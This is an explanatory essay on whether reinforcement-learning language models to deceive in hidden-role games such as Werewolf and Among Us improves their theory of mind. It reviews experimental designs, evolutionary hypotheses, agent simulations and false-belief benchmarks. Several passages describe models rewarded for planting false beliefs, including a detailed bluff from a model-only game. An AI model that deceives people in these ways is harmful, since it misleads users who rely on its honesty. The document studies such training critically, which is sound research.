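# Does training language models to deceive improve their theory of mind?

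## What the claim says and what would show it to be true

Some researchers hold that a language model can learn to track what other people believe by practising deception. The party game Werewolf is a simple example. A few players are secretly werewolves, and the rest are villagers. Each night the werewolves choose a villager to kill, and each day the surviving players argue over who the werewolves are and vote one person out. A model that plays a werewolf must work out what each villager suspects. If one villager has noticed that the model never votes against a certain player, the model must explain why. If another suspects someone innocent, the model need only agree. These researchers argue that playing a werewolf repeatedly should make a model better at knowing what people think.

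The argument has some gaps. A model might learn to win at Werewolf without learning much about what the villagers believe. It might learn to track the villagers' beliefs but be no better at tracking anyone else's. And it might have learned just as much from a game in which nobody lies. Few experiments so far distinguish between these possibilities.

### The terms

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, knowledge, desires and intentions to others and to use them to predict or influence what they do. The phrase comes from a 1978 paper by Premack and Woodruff on chimpanzees, according to Nguyen's *A Survey of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (2025). The part at issue here is belief modelling, which means accurately tracking what another agent believes, even when that belief is false. In the game Werewolf, for example, a werewolf who has persuaded the village that the baker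 is guilty must remember both that the village believes this and that it is untrue. Psychologists test this skill with false-belief tests, questions that a person can answer correctly only by separating what a character believes from what is true.

Beliefs can be about other beliefs, and the order of a belief is the number of levels it contains. "Ann thinks the baker is a werewolf" is first order, and "Ann thinks Bob thinks the baker is a werewolf" is second order. A good bluff can depend on second-order beliefs. *The benchmark where AIs have to lie to win* (Patel, 2026) describes a match of Blood on the Clocktower, a more complex relative of Werewolf, played entirely by language models. The leader of the evil team was posing as an Investigator, a role that learns who might be evil. An accomplice privately suggested that the leader accuse the accomplice, and the leader did. The village executed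 the accomplice, another player's special power confirmed that the dead player had been evil, and the leader became the most trusted player. The trick worked only if the villagers thought that the leader knew who was evil, which is a second-order belief.

Reinforcement learning samples a model's outputs, scores them with a reward, and makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. For Werewolf, the simplest reward is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, given at the end of the game. Training then makes the outputs from winning games more probable, so nobody has to specify what a good lie looks like. Researchers can also reward something narrower than winning. They can give a fooling reward when the other agent ends the exchange with a false belief, or a belief-accuracy reward when the model correctly states what another agent believes or knows, whether or not it has misled anyone. Deception training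 rewards a model for causing another agent to hold a false belief.

Werewolf is a hidden-role game, in which some players secretly work against the rest and must conceal it. *Hidden-Role Games* (Carminati, Zhang and Farina, 2023) also includes in this class Mafia (another name for Werewolf), Avalon, and computer networks where some machines may be corrupt. Training on a hidden-role game need not be deception training, though. In *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Sarkar, Liu and Xia (2025) trained the crewmates in a version of Among Us, where crewmates carry out tasks while a hidden impostor kills them off. A crewmate's message earned more reward the more certain it made the other crewmates of the impostor's true identity. Like a reward for fooling other players, this reward depends on what they believe, but it increases as their beliefs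 become more accurate.

### Games as tests and games as training

Much of the enthusiasm for these games is about using them as tests. In February 2026 Google DeepMind added Werewolf to Game Arena, a public platform launched with the data-science site Kaggle, where AI models play against one another. Writing for the company in *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*, Kelly (2026) explains that because a model must play both sides, the game tests whether it can detect manipulation by others and lets researchers probe its own capacity for deception "without the stakes of real-world deployment". None of this requires the model to learn anything from playing. Patel's 386 ranking games of Blood on the Clocktower were also a test, since they compared models that had already been trained.

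The organisers of the MindGames Challenge, a 2025 competition at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, used more ambitious language. NeurIPS's *The MindGames Challenge* lists gaps in what language-model agents can do, including modelling beliefs, detecting deception and coordinating under uncertainty, and groups these under theory of mind. The competition's stated aim is "testing and advancing" the agents' cooperative intelligence through social-deduction and coordination tasks. Yao posted the invitation to competitors, *Neurips 2025 Competition (Call for Participation)* (2025), under the heading "Advancing Theory-of-Mind in LLM Agents".

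A contest can advance a field even if no model learns theory of mind from play, because teams may simply build better agents. The results suggest that this happened often. *MINDGAMES* (2026), the account by the organisers and participating teams, covers 944 agents from 76 teams. In the division for small models, four of the six top entries had trained on records of games. In the unrestricted division, five of the six had no training for the task and relied on stronger models with careful prompts and supporting software. The organisers also did not treat lying as the only route to the skills they wanted. They chose Codenames, in which a player must find a one-word clue that a teammate will interpret correctly, and two games of strategy and trust, as well as Mafia.

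The training claim is that playing deception games builds a model's theory of mind. Plastic Labs raises this as an open question in a company research post, *SPIRAL Letting LLMs Teach Themselves Through Self Play*, asking whether the social skills models need to win at Mafia or Werewolf would carry over to life outside the games. Jiang, Shi and colleagues (2026) argue in *One Model, All Roles* that models develop social intelligence by conversing and competing with copies of themselves, including at Werewolf. Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026) make the most direct form of the claim in *Playing Along*, reporting that rewarding a model only for fooling others improved its theory of mind. *An Arms Race in Theory-of-Mind* (2023) explored a related idea earlier, without language models. It simulated evolutionary pressure on populations of simple agents with different levels of theory of mind, and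 agents that investigated deception had to be one level above the deceivers to dominate them.

Evidence that a game tests theory of mind doesn't show that training on the game improves theory of mind. An eye chart tests eyesight, but someone who read the same chart every morning would soon score perfectly by memorising the letters, without seeing any better. Similarly, a model trained on Werewolf could score well at Werewolf for reasons that have little to do with tracking what other players believe.

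The games are also imperfect tests. In the final stage of the MindGames contest, half of the 882 Mafia games contained at least one error, most often an invalid move. *MINDGAMES* warns that the Mafia rankings may reflect robustness to other players' errors as much as strategic skill. In a Carnegie Mellon University thesis on Among Us, Mirakhor (2026) found that, across 21 families of models and more than 8,700 games, ratings based on wins tracked how well crewmates detected impostors but did not capture the impostors' deception at all. An impostor can win because the crewmates are careless. A rising win rate during training is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned to deceive, and even weaker evidence that it has learned to model beliefs.

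### Three versions of the training claim

The modest, or in-task, version of the claim is that deception training improves belief modelling within the training task. To show this, an experimenter needs to measure belief modelling before and after training, keeping the task and opponents the same. The measure has to be the same both times, and it has to test belief modelling directly rather than count wins.

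Xiao and colleagues' set-up shows how such a measure can work. One model, the attacker, tries to extract a private fact, such as which department an employee named Diana works in. A second model, the defender, tries to leave the attacker satisfied with a wrong answer. At every turn, the attacker writes down what it believes and the defender writes down its estimate of those beliefs, so that a third model can compare the two. If Diana works in Support but the defender has just convinced the attacker that she works in Logistics, the correct estimate is Logistics. A defender that answers Support has given Diana's actual department instead of the one the attacker believes she works in.

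A study can easily measure role guessing when it means to measure belief modelling. *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (Zhang, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) usefully separates social reading, which covers inferring hidden roles and predicting other players' decisions, from social influence, which covers steering votes and approvals. It also separates a reward for winning from a reward for naming the hidden roles correctly. But a player who works out that the baker is a werewolf has learned the baker's role, not what Ann believes about the baker. Villagers mainly need to discover who the werewolves are, whereas a werewolf knows this from the start and needs to find out only what the villagers think. A training study that reports better role guessing has therefore shown a social skill, and arguably part of theory of mind where the guess rests on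 a player's intentions, but belief modelling has to be tested separately. Mirakhor asked the agents for their beliefs at fixed points during meetings, and the answers were well calibrated, meaning that the agents' confidence matched how often they were right.

Deception training may improve a model's belief modelling only on the training task. The transfer version of the claim is that it improves belief modelling on tasks that differ from those used in training. This can be tested by giving the model a held-out test, one not used in training, before and after deception training.

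How much such a test shows depends on how different it is from the training task. Playing a new opponent in the same game is only slightly different, and playing a different hidden-role game is somewhat more so. A story about a character who has missed some piece of news, or a conversation with a user who has misunderstood an instruction, is more different still, and it is closer to what people want from an assistant. The difference matters because a model can learn patterns that hold only in one game. It may learn that villagers tend to suspect whoever speaks last, which will improve its estimates of what villagers think but be useless anywhere else. It may also come to expect hidden motives from everyone, which could make it worse at modelling an honest person. Transfer is not automatic. *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind* (2025) concludes that small models trained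 with reinforcement learning do not acquire a theory of mind that carries over to other tasks.

Even a clear gain on a test very different from the training task wouldn't show that learning to deceive caused it, because deception training also gives a model a lot of practice at conversing, keeping track of who said what, and answering in the expected format. A comparative version of the claim is therefore that deception training improves belief modelling more than training without deception does. Testing it requires a matched control, a second model that starts from the same weights, goes through the same training procedure, and has the same number of conversations of about the same length with the same partners. The two models should differ only in whether they are rewarded for producing a false belief.

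Several existing designs cannot meet this standard. Jiang and colleagues have a single model play all the roles at once, so in Werewolf it learns both from lying and from catching liars. In their outcome-based experiments, Zhang and colleagues rotate the trained player through honest and dishonest roles. If a model trained this way improves, nobody can tell which role caused the improvement.

As a control, one could train a second model on the honest side of the same game, as Sarkar and colleagues did with their crewmates, or on a cooperative game such as Codenames. One could also keep the conversation fixed and replace the reward for fooling the partner with a reward for belief accuracy, as Xiao and colleagues did. The belief-accuracy reward directly trains what the experimenter then measures, which gives that model an advantage within the training task, so it is fairer to compare the models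 on a held-out test that neither has trained for. If the control model is still instructed to mislead its partner, this comparison isolates only the effect of rewarding deception, and a separate control would have to remove the deception.

### What depends on the answer

An assistant with better belief modelling could notice that a user is working from an outdated assumption, or that two colleagues have understood the same message differently. If deception training were the best way to improve belief modelling, developers would have to weigh that benefit against the risks of teaching a widely used system to mislead people. The comparative version of the claim fails if honest training works at least as well. Developers could then get the same benefit without those risks by training the model on cooperation or perspective-taking, and improving theory of mind would be no reason to train a general-purpose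 assistant to deceive.

Training models to deceive carries risks. Nguyen points out that a stronger theory of mind by itself allows more targeted fraud and misinformation, and deception training would give models both that ability and practice in using it to deceive. It would also work against habits that developers have deliberately instilled. Several MindGames teams found their models reluctant to lie outright even when playing the Mafia role, which calls for lying, and *MINDGAMES* attributes this to a bias towards truthfulness from earlier training on human feedback.

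Some uses of deception training do not depend on the comparative version of the claim. Xiao and colleagues want a defender that misleads data thieves, so deceiving the other party is itself the goal. Someone who builds such a system has to justify the deception on its own merits, and can do so whether or not the training teaches the model anything about minds in general.

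## Why deceiving and helping could each teach belief modelling

Training by reward teaches a skill only if the skill helps to earn the reward. Rewarding a model for fooling a listener will therefore improve its belief modelling only if knowing what the listener believes makes its lies work better. Likewise, rewarding it for helping will improve its belief modelling only if this knowledge makes its help more useful. Before comparing deceptive with honest training, it helps to ask how much knowing the listener's beliefs improves lying and how much it improves helping.

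### The case for deception

Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, trace the link between lying and theory of mind in psychology to a 1983 paper by Wimmer and Perner, who also introduced the false-belief test. Someone who plans a deception has to treat the other person's false belief as a step in the plan. Suppose a girl has hidden biscuits under her bed and wants her brother to search the cupboard. She must first get him to believe the biscuits are in the cupboard, and she can hardly plan that without some idea that he could believe something untrue.

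Lying also separates the listener's beliefs from the speaker's, which honest conversation tends to keep aligned. When a speaker tells the truth and the listener believes it, they end up agreeing, so the speaker can work out what the listener thinks by consulting their own beliefs. A model could often rely on this shortcut in friendly conversation, but it gives the wrong answer after a successful lie, such as the werewolf's story about the baker.

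A lie can also contradict something the listener has correctly observed, which a true statement cannot. If a werewolf falsely claims to have voted against the baker and Ann remembers the vote, the claim hurts the werewolf more than silence would. A liar therefore has to know what each listener has seen, and a liar who doesn't is penalised by losing the game.

Finally, a deceiver's opponents adapt. Once the villagers grow suspicious, a werewolf has to consider what they think it is trying to make them believe, which is a second-order question. In the evolutionary simulation of deception described earlier, agents that investigated deceivers had to reason one level above them to dominate. Such a contest could keep getting harder without anyone designing harder exercises, whereas a helper has no reason to improve once its partner understands.

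This is a good argument about planned lies, but a lie can also succeed without a plan. *Negotiating with other minds* (De Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij, 2015) describes simulations in which associative learning, or even stress, produced apparently deceptive behaviour without any reasoning about minds. A model could likewise learn to win at Werewolf without such reasoning.

If tracking beliefs matters in these games, models that do well on theory-of-mind tests should also play them well. In *SOCIALGYM*, He, Zhou and Sap (2026) ran a tournament of 22 social games between ten language models and found this pattern. The models' ranking in hidden-role games correlated at 0.90 and 0.87 with their rankings on two theory-of-mind benchmarks, where 1 would mean an identical order. But it also correlated at 0.81 and 0.76 with their rankings on two benchmarks of general knowledge and reasoning, so general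 ability may explain much of the pattern. Models that were good at catching deceivers were also not always good at deceiving. In Resistance, a game in which hidden spies sabotage missions, GPT-5-mini was the best of the ten at playing the honest side but only average as a spy.

One of their results is more specific to theory of mind. In Chameleon, every player but one knows a secret word, and the players who know it must give clues that prove this to one another without revealing the word to the outsider. How well models kept the word out of their clues correlated at 0.85 with a benchmark on what the people in a conversation know, and at no more than 0.51 with the general benchmarks. But the players keeping the secret are the honest majority, so the result links belief modelling to concealment, not specifically to lying. It also comes from testing finished models, not from training them on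 the game.

### Machiavellian and Vygotskian intelligence

Researchers have long disagreed about a similar question in human evolution. According to the Machiavellian intelligence hypothesis, which Byrne and Whiten set out in a 1988 book, social cognition evolved because it let individuals deceive and manipulate others to their own advantage. *Why are there so many explanations for primate brain evolution?*, a review of the field, credits the original proposal to Humphrey. If the hypothesis also explains why people can reason about beliefs within beliefs, that ability should help in some competitive situations.

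Moll and Tomasello replied in 2007 with the Vygotskian intelligence hypothesis, named after the psychologist Lev Vygotsky, who in the 1930s emphasised the role of collaboration, communication and teaching in intelligence. They accepted the Machiavellian account for other primates, whose societies they regarded as essentially competitive, but argued that human societies are cooperative and required a new kind of intelligence. To carry a log together, for example, two people need a shared goal, and each has to understand what the other intends to do.

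As evidence for the cooperative view, Tomasello and Moll (2010) describe a comparison of human children with two species of ape. All three did about equally well on problems about space, quantity and causes, but the children did much better on social problems, which involved imitation, gestures and reading intentions. This is strong evidence against the idea that humans simply have more general intelligence. It is weaker evidence against the Machiavellian hypothesis, because reading intentions is as useful for deceiving as for cooperating. Imitation and gesture fit the cooperative account better, since they let one individual learn from or inform another.

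The cooperative account also has problems. According to the review of primate brain evolution, Moll and Tomasello misunderstood other primates, because monkeys and apes also live in cooperative groups, which provide benefits such as protection from predators. A special explanation for a single species should be a last resort, according to the same review. Cooperation also does not always require theory of mind. Lions and wolves hunt together, but researchers can describe even these complex hunts as animals taking fixed roles and responding to simple cues.

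Both hypotheses concern why an ability spread over many generations, among animals that competed and cooperated throughout their lives, so neither directly supports a claim about training. Whether practice at deceiving improves an individual's theory of mind is a separate question, which psychologists have tested by teaching young children to deceive. Still, the evolutionary debate shows that deception and cooperation are both serious candidates, so it helps to compare them in a case simple enough to calculate.

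### What one fact about the listener is worth

Suppose there are three boxes, A, B and C, and the prize is in C. A listener has privately looked into either A or B and seen that it is empty. Before she opens one box, a speaker who knows where the prize is may say one sentence to her.

Take a helper, who wants her to find the prize but may say only "box X is empty". If she has already looked into A, then "box B is empty" leaves only C, and she finds the prize. "Box A is empty" tells her nothing new, so she guesses between B and C and is right half the time. A helper who doesn't know which box she saw will choose the useful sentence half the time, and so succeeds with probability

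½ × 1 + ½ × ½ = ¾.

A helper who does know which box she saw always succeeds.

A liar wants her to miss the prize and may say only "the prize is in X". She believes this unless she has seen that X is empty, in which case she guesses between the other two boxes. If the prize is in C and she has looked into A, then "the prize is in B" sends her to B, and she misses the prize. If the liar says "the prize is in A", she knows this is false and guesses between B and C, so she misses the prize half the time. A liar who doesn't know which box she saw therefore also succeeds ¾ of the time, and one who knows always succeeds.

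Knowing which box she saw raises the chance of success by ¼ for both speakers. Both use the knowledge in the same way, by naming the empty box that she hasn't looked into. A reinforcement-learning reward of 1 for success would therefore give a helper and a liar the same incentive to work out what she had seen. Both would still receive an average reward of ¾ if they didn't work it out.

The example ends after one sentence, so it leaves out one way that lying can require more belief modelling than helping. If the conversation went on, the liar would have to remember that the listener now believed something false, while the helper and the listener would agree about where the prize was. A longer example could make the helper track a false belief too, by using a listener who starts out with one, such as a colleague who missed the latest change of plan.

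### Distrust and shared conventions

The liar succeeds only if the listener believes him. Suppose instead that she knows he wants her to fail and assumes that he always lies. If she has seen that A is empty and he says "the prize is in B", she opens C. He can beat her by truthfully saying "the prize is in C", which leads her to open B. He no longer needs to know which box she looked into, because the truth would mislead her either way. But a suspicious opponent forces him into higher-order reasoning, because he has to know what she thinks of him.

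However, she can ignore him and choose at random between the two boxes she hasn't seen. She then finds the prize half the time whatever he says. Knowing which box she saw raised his average reward by ¼ when she trusted him, but it no longer helps him. Reinforcement learning also has no signal to learn from, because every sentence earns the same reward on average.

Economists use the term "cheap talk" for messages that bind nobody and don't directly affect anyone's payoff. In Crawford and Sobel's 1982 model, such messages can carry less information the further the speaker's interests diverge from the listener's, and beyond a certain point they carry none. So a listener should ignore cheap talk from a speaker whose interests she knows are completely opposed to hers. Hidden-role games such as Werewolf avoid this problem because the villagers don't know who their enemies are. Most speakers are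 honest, so a villager who ignored everyone would lose useful information, and the werewolves benefit from the trust that honest players have earned.

Simulated agents can also learn this kind of distrust. In work that Alon summarises in *Theory of Mind in Partially Observed, Mixed-Motive Games*, a seller tries to infer a buyer's preferences from its behaviour. A buyer with theory of mind feigns interest in the item it likes less, and a seller that can anticipate this changes its beliefs less in response. Alon also found that agents with high levels of theory of mind saw through bluffs but tended to read intentions into random or harmless behaviour. These results suggest that an arms race may not keep improving both sides. An opponent might respond to deception by no longer listening, or by seeing deception everywhere, and neither would give a model much practice at forming accurate beliefs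 about other people.

Helping can also fail to teach belief modelling when the partners share a convention. Suppose the helper and the listener agree beforehand that the helper will always name the box before the one with the prize, with C coming before A. When the prize is in C, the helper says "box B is empty", which is true, and the listener goes straight to C. The helper succeeds every time without knowing which box the listener saw. Two copies of a model that train together for long enough could settle on a code like this and stop needing to model each other. A helper who keeps meeting strangers can't rely on a private code, so it still has to consider what each stranger knows.

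### Which orders of theory of mind paid in simulations

The box example covers one message and one fact. De Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij have simulated longer interactions in competitive, cooperative and mixed settings, comparing how well agents with different orders of theory of mind did. A zero-order agent attributes no beliefs to anyone and predicts others from their past behaviour, while higher-order agents can also reason about the other player's beliefs, to the depth their order allows. Because the researchers built these abilities in, the simulations measure how much each order helps an agent but do not show agents acquiring theory of mind through play.

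#### Competition

The competitive games were three versions of rock-paper-scissors and a bidding game. In an example from *How much does it help to know what she knows you know?* (De Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij, 2013), a zero-order agent expects, based on past games, that its opponent will play rock with probability 0.5, paper with 0.3 and scissors with 0.2. With 1 point for a win and −1 for a loss, paper has an expected score of 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3, higher than rock or scissors, so the agent plays paper.

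A first-order agent also considers what the opponent expects. If it thinks that the opponent expects rock from it with probability 0.4, paper with 0.5 and scissors with 0.1, it can work out the opponent's best move in the same way:

- rock is worth 0.1 − 0.5 = −0.4 to the opponent
- paper is worth 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3
- scissors is worth 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1

The agent therefore predicts paper and, if it is confident enough in this prediction, plays scissors. Agents gain confidence in an order of theory of mind when its predictions come true and lose confidence when they fail.

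First-order agents clearly beat zero-order agents in all four games, and second-order agents generally beat first-order ones. Third-order agents had only a small advantage over second-order opponents, and fourth-order agents had hardly any over third-order ones. In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, the agent that learned faster usually won matches between third- and fourth-order agents. The researchers at first suspected that three possible moves were too few for deeper reasoning to help, but the results were much the same with five moves.

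De Weerd and colleagues' explanation is that when a second-order agent faces a third-order one, all its predictions fail, so it loses confidence and falls back on simpler play. It regains confidence when the third-order agent tries to exploit the simpler play, and this constant switching makes the second-order agent hard to predict. They also found that in simple games like rock-paper-scissors, an agent gained more from remembering its opponent's past moves than from modelling the opponent's mind. In the bidding game, where players must plan how to spend five tokens over five rounds, theory of mind offered benefits that memory did not.

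These results support the Machiavellian hypothesis up to second-order theory of mind, but they are indirect evidence about deception because the players never speak and so never lie. In each game, a player can also break even on average against any opponent by choosing at random, which involves no theory of mind. Poker players can likewise bluff at frequencies worked out in advance, without modelling their particular opponent.

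#### Cooperation

De Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij studied a cooperative game in *Higher-order theory of mind in Tacit Communication Game*. Two players each have a token and a target square on a grid of nine squares, but only one player, the sender, knows the targets. The sender moves first and must finish on its own target. Its route is the only clue it can give the receiver, who then chooses a square. The researchers counted how many attempts failed before a pair had succeeded at every combination of targets.

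This table shows failed attempts in the Tacit Communication Game by order of theory of mind. In each cell, the first number is for senders that prefer short routes, and the second is for senders that prefer short routes crossing the receiver's target.

| | Zero-order receiver | First-order receiver | Second-order receiver |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Zero-order sender** | 771 / 776 | 49 / 7 | 290 / 109 |
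| **First-order sender** | 221 / 225 | 139 / 85 | 108 / 13 |
| **Second-order sender** | 258 / 249 | 52 / 0 | 144 / 0 |

Two zero-order agents did worse than chance because they learned contradictory lessons from each failure. When the receiver saw a route and went to the wrong square, the sender concluded that this route would always send the receiver there, while the receiver concluded that the square was wrong for that route and went somewhere else the next time. A first-order receiver avoids this by considering what the sender will now expect it to do.

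Second-order theory of mind could remove failures altogether. Suppose the receiver's target is the top-right corner and the sender's is the top-left, with both tokens starting in the centre. If the sender goes right, up, left, left, it also crosses the middle-right square, which the receiver might take to be its own target. If the sender goes up, right, left, left instead, the only other square it crosses is the top-middle one. The receiver can rule that square out, because if it were the receiver's target, the sender would have taken the shorter route of up and left. A second-order sender works out how the receiver will interpret each route and chooses the unambiguous one. This higher-order reasoning about another agent's beliefs helps the sender without any deception or conflict of interest.

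More theory of mind sometimes made communication worse. With a zero-order sender, replacing a first-order receiver with a second-order one raised the number of failures from 49 to 290, or from 7 to 109 when senders preferred to cross the receiver's target. An agent does best when it reasons exactly one order above its partner, and a second-order receiver can credit a simple sender with thoughts the sender doesn't have. Theory of mind also helped only in setting up communication. De Weerd and colleagues expect it to do little to maintain an agreement once a pair has settled what a route means, as in the box example with a convention.

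#### Negotiation

Most real interactions mix cooperation with competition. In the simulations in *Negotiating with other minds*, two agents traded coloured chips that they needed to cross a board, and neither knew where the other was trying to go. Zero-order agents could reach good deals, but each did better by conceding more slowly, and when neither conceded at all, negotiation collapsed. A first-order agent, which has theory of mind, prevented the collapse by taking its partner's goals into account, but a stubborn zero-order partner then took most of the gain.

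De Weerd and colleagues found that agents with second-order theory of mind usually got the larger share against first-order agents, but did no better than first-order agents against a zero-order partner. Two second-order agents split the gains fairly evenly, and neither could gain more by reducing the total. *Agent-based models for higher-order theory of mind* (de Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij, 2014) reported that earlier negotiation simulations, in which agents made single offers, had also shown diminishing returns above second order.

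In the 2015 study, 27 students also negotiated with the agents. The students' offers looked significantly more like second-order reasoning when they faced a second-order agent, though nobody had told them the agents differed. So a sophisticated partner can draw out higher-order reasoning within a few games, in a setting where both sides can gain. The students were using an ability they already had, and the study did not test whether they were better at it afterwards.

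Higher-order theory of mind does seem to help more reliably in competition than in cooperation. De Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij (2022) later explained this in *Higher-order theory of mind is especially useful in unpredictable negotiations*, arguing that theory of mind is most useful when past behaviour is a poor guide to what others will do. Competitors try to be unpredictable, so theory of mind stays valuable to them. It is less necessary between partners, who try to be predictable.

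But changing circumstances can also create unpredictability. The 2022 simulations had two agents compete to trade with a third, and varied how much the game changed from one round to the next. When the board, chips and goals stayed the same, a first-order agent facing a zero-order rival gained 16.8 points from negotiating, compared with 14.8 for a zero-order agent in the same position. When all three changed every round, the first-order agent gained 22 points and the zero-order agent gained none. Third-order reasoning brought some further benefit, but fourth-order reasoning added nothing beyond that. If the same holds for language models, a designer could make honest training more demanding by varying the partners, their goals and what they know, without rewarding deception.

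## False-belief stories as tests, and the objections to them

To find out whether playing Werewolf has improved a model's belief modelling, researchers need a test other than Werewolf, and most have used short stories from child psychology. *A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025), which covers 58 papers, found that most of the work so far had used false-belief tests, usually in one of two designs from the 1980s. The stories are easy to run and score, but a model can answer many of them correctly without tracking what anyone believes.

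### The two classic stories

In the unexpected-transfer task, better known as the Sally-Anne test, Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves the room. While she is out, Anne moves the marble to a box. The person taking the test then answers three questions:

- Where will Sally look for her marble? (in the basket)
- Where is the marble really? (in the box)
- Where was the marble at the beginning? (in the basket)

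Sally will look in the basket because she didn't see Anne move the marble. Someone who answers "the box" has assumed that Sally knows what they know. Their answers to the reality and memory questions show whether they followed the story. In a second-order version, the question is where Anne thinks Sally will look.

In Wimmer and Perner's original study, a boy called Maxi leaves chocolate in a blue cupboard and his mother moves it to a green one. None of the three- to four-year-olds pointed to the blue cupboard, but 57% of the four- to six-year-olds and 86% of the six- to nine-year-olds did, as Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn (2026) recount in *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models*.

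The unexpected-contents task uses a misleading container. For example, a bag full of popcorn is labeled "chocolate". Sam has never seen the bag and can't see inside it, but she reads the label, so she should believe the bag contains chocolate. A control question checks that the test-taker knows it contains popcorn.

Both stories have shortcuts. In the Sally-Anne test, the belief question and the memory question have the same answer, so a model can get the belief question right by always naming the marble's first location. In the popcorn story, a model can repeat the label. A model can also get the belief question right in both stories by assuming that the character is always wrong.

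### What the larger benchmarks add

ToMi, a 2019 collection of more than 1,000 computer-generated stories, turned the Sally-Anne test into a large benchmark. In one example, Jackson and Chloe enter a hall, and a pair of boots is in the bathtub. Jackson leaves, and Chloe moves the boots to the pantry. Chloe will look for the boots in the pantry, but she thinks Jackson will search the bathtub. ToMi adds irrelevant characters and sentences, and in some stories the character stays and sees the move, so the right answer is a true belief. *TimeToM* (2024) notes that guessing scores 50% because each question offers two answers.

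ToMi also has flaws unrelated to theory of mind. *Minding Language Models' (Lack of) Theory of Mind* (2023) reports that some second-order questions have the wrong answer marked as correct. Some stories also leave it unclear where a container is, so people's answers vary with the object the story mentions. According to *Understanding Social Reasoning in Language Models with Language Models* (2023), the paper that introduced BigToM, ToMi covers only changes of location, doesn't make clear who can see what, and lacks some of the controls needed to interpret its scores.

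Later benchmarks use more varied material and questions. Hi-ToM includes questions about beliefs nested beyond second order, the limit of earlier datasets. A language model wrote BigToM's stories, each about one character and one key action, and the questions cover what the character perceives, believes, wants and does. FANToM uses conversations in which some characters miss part of what the others say. *On Emergent Social World Models* (2026) describes OpenToM as keeping the moved object, which observers may or may not see, but using it for several kinds of task. ToMBench also includes social tasks other than false belief, such as recognising hints and social blunders.

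These benchmarks differ greatly in difficulty. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn, 2026) collects results for 14 models and settings. All of them scored at least 93% on a corrected version of BigToM, which leaves little room for training to improve the scores. The best score was 44% on one of FANToM's measures, which gives a model credit only if it answers a whole set of questions correctly. A model could improve on that measure just by making fewer careless mistakes.

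Researchers still reuse the same questions. *Jev-ToM*, an evaluation from October 2026, consists of 11,117 existing questions from nine benchmarks, including all six described here, put into a common format. Models may have been trained on any of the older questions.

### The dispute over the early scores

The argument about what these scores mean began in early 2023. In *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models*, Kosinski (2023) gave 40 false-belief tasks to a series of models. The first version of GPT-3 solved about 40% of them, GPT-3.5 solved 90%, and GPT-4 solved 95%. Kosinski compared GPT-3.5 to a seven-year-old, and suggested that an ability like theory of mind might have emerged as a by-product of better language skills.

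Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, altered two of Kosinski's stories slightly, in ways that should have changed the answer. In one altered story, slightly reworded here, a bag is full of popcorn and has no chocolate in it. The bag is transparent plastic, so anyone can see the contents, but it is labelled "chocolate". Sam, who has never seen the bag before, finds it and reads the label. The model then completes the sentence "She believes that the bag is full of".

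GPT-3.5 gave "chocolate" a probability of 95% and "popcorn" 0%. It made the same mistake when Sam could not read (98%), when a friend she trusted had told her what was in the bag (97%), and when Sam had filled the bag and written the label herself (87%). In the other story, Mark moves a cat from a basket to a box while John is at school. GPT-3.5 predicted with 99% probability that Mark himself would think the cat was still in the basket.

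Ullman argued that a few failures of this kind should outweigh Kosinski's high average. If a machine answers 100 small multiplication problems correctly but fails completely on 213 × 261, we should conclude that it has memorised the small ones, not that it is 99% of the way to knowing how to multiply.

Kosinski responded by making the test much harder. In the revised study, *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks* (Kosinski, 2023), each task had a false-belief story and three true-belief controls. In the controls for the popcorn task, Sam looks inside the bag, the label is correct, or a cousin tells her what the bag contains. Kosinski also reversed all four stories, swapping popcorn and chocolate. Each of the eight stories had one question about the facts and one about the belief, and a model had to answer all 16 correctly to solve the task. A model choosing at random between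 two answers would solve it once in 2¹⁶ = 65,536 attempts on average.

GPT-3.5's score fell from 90% to 60% when Kosinski revised the stories, and to 20% with the true-belief controls. GPT-4's score fell only from 95% to 75%, about the level of a six-year-old. Much of GPT-3.5's early success came from stories that a model could pass by assuming the character was wrong, but this shortcut can't explain GPT-4's score. In *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, a letter about the published study, Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025) asked for further controls, like those used in animal research, to rule out explanations such as associative learning.

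Kosinski also argued that a model might fail the transparent-bag story because it doesn't understand transparency. Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, tested this by changing the story a little at a time. The models often failed because they did not infer that someone who sees a transparent container will recognise what is in it. This gap in common sense about seeing may leave other parts of theory of mind intact, but a model that can't work out what someone has seen will often be wrong about what that person believes.

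### Clever Hans and the human comparison

In *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?*, Shapira, Levy and colleagues (2023) turned Ullman's alterations into a larger test. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's body language. The researchers wanted to know whether language models were also relying on cues that had little to do with the task.

GPT-4 scored 97.5% on the original unexpected-transfer stories, but 0% when the containers were transparent or when the object was on top of them instead of inside. An older model, davinci-002, scored 67% and 71% on the same two alterations. Newer models were better at the standard story but worse at some altered versions, as one would expect if they had learned the standard plot more thoroughly.

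Shapira and colleagues suggest that ordinary writing may be partly responsible. People rarely write that someone looked at a bag of popcorn and correctly believed it was popcorn. When a story mentions a misleading label, a character is usually misled by it, so a model that predicts likely text will predict a mistaken belief.

Models could also have memorised the tests. Keller and Eisenmann point out that GPT-4's training data probably included the earlier theory-of-mind datasets. Shapira and colleagues found that models did best on the oldest datasets, though they note that researchers may also have made newer ones harder on purpose. Writing new stories guards against a model repeating an answer it has seen, but a model that has learned the plot could still pass by filling in the new names.

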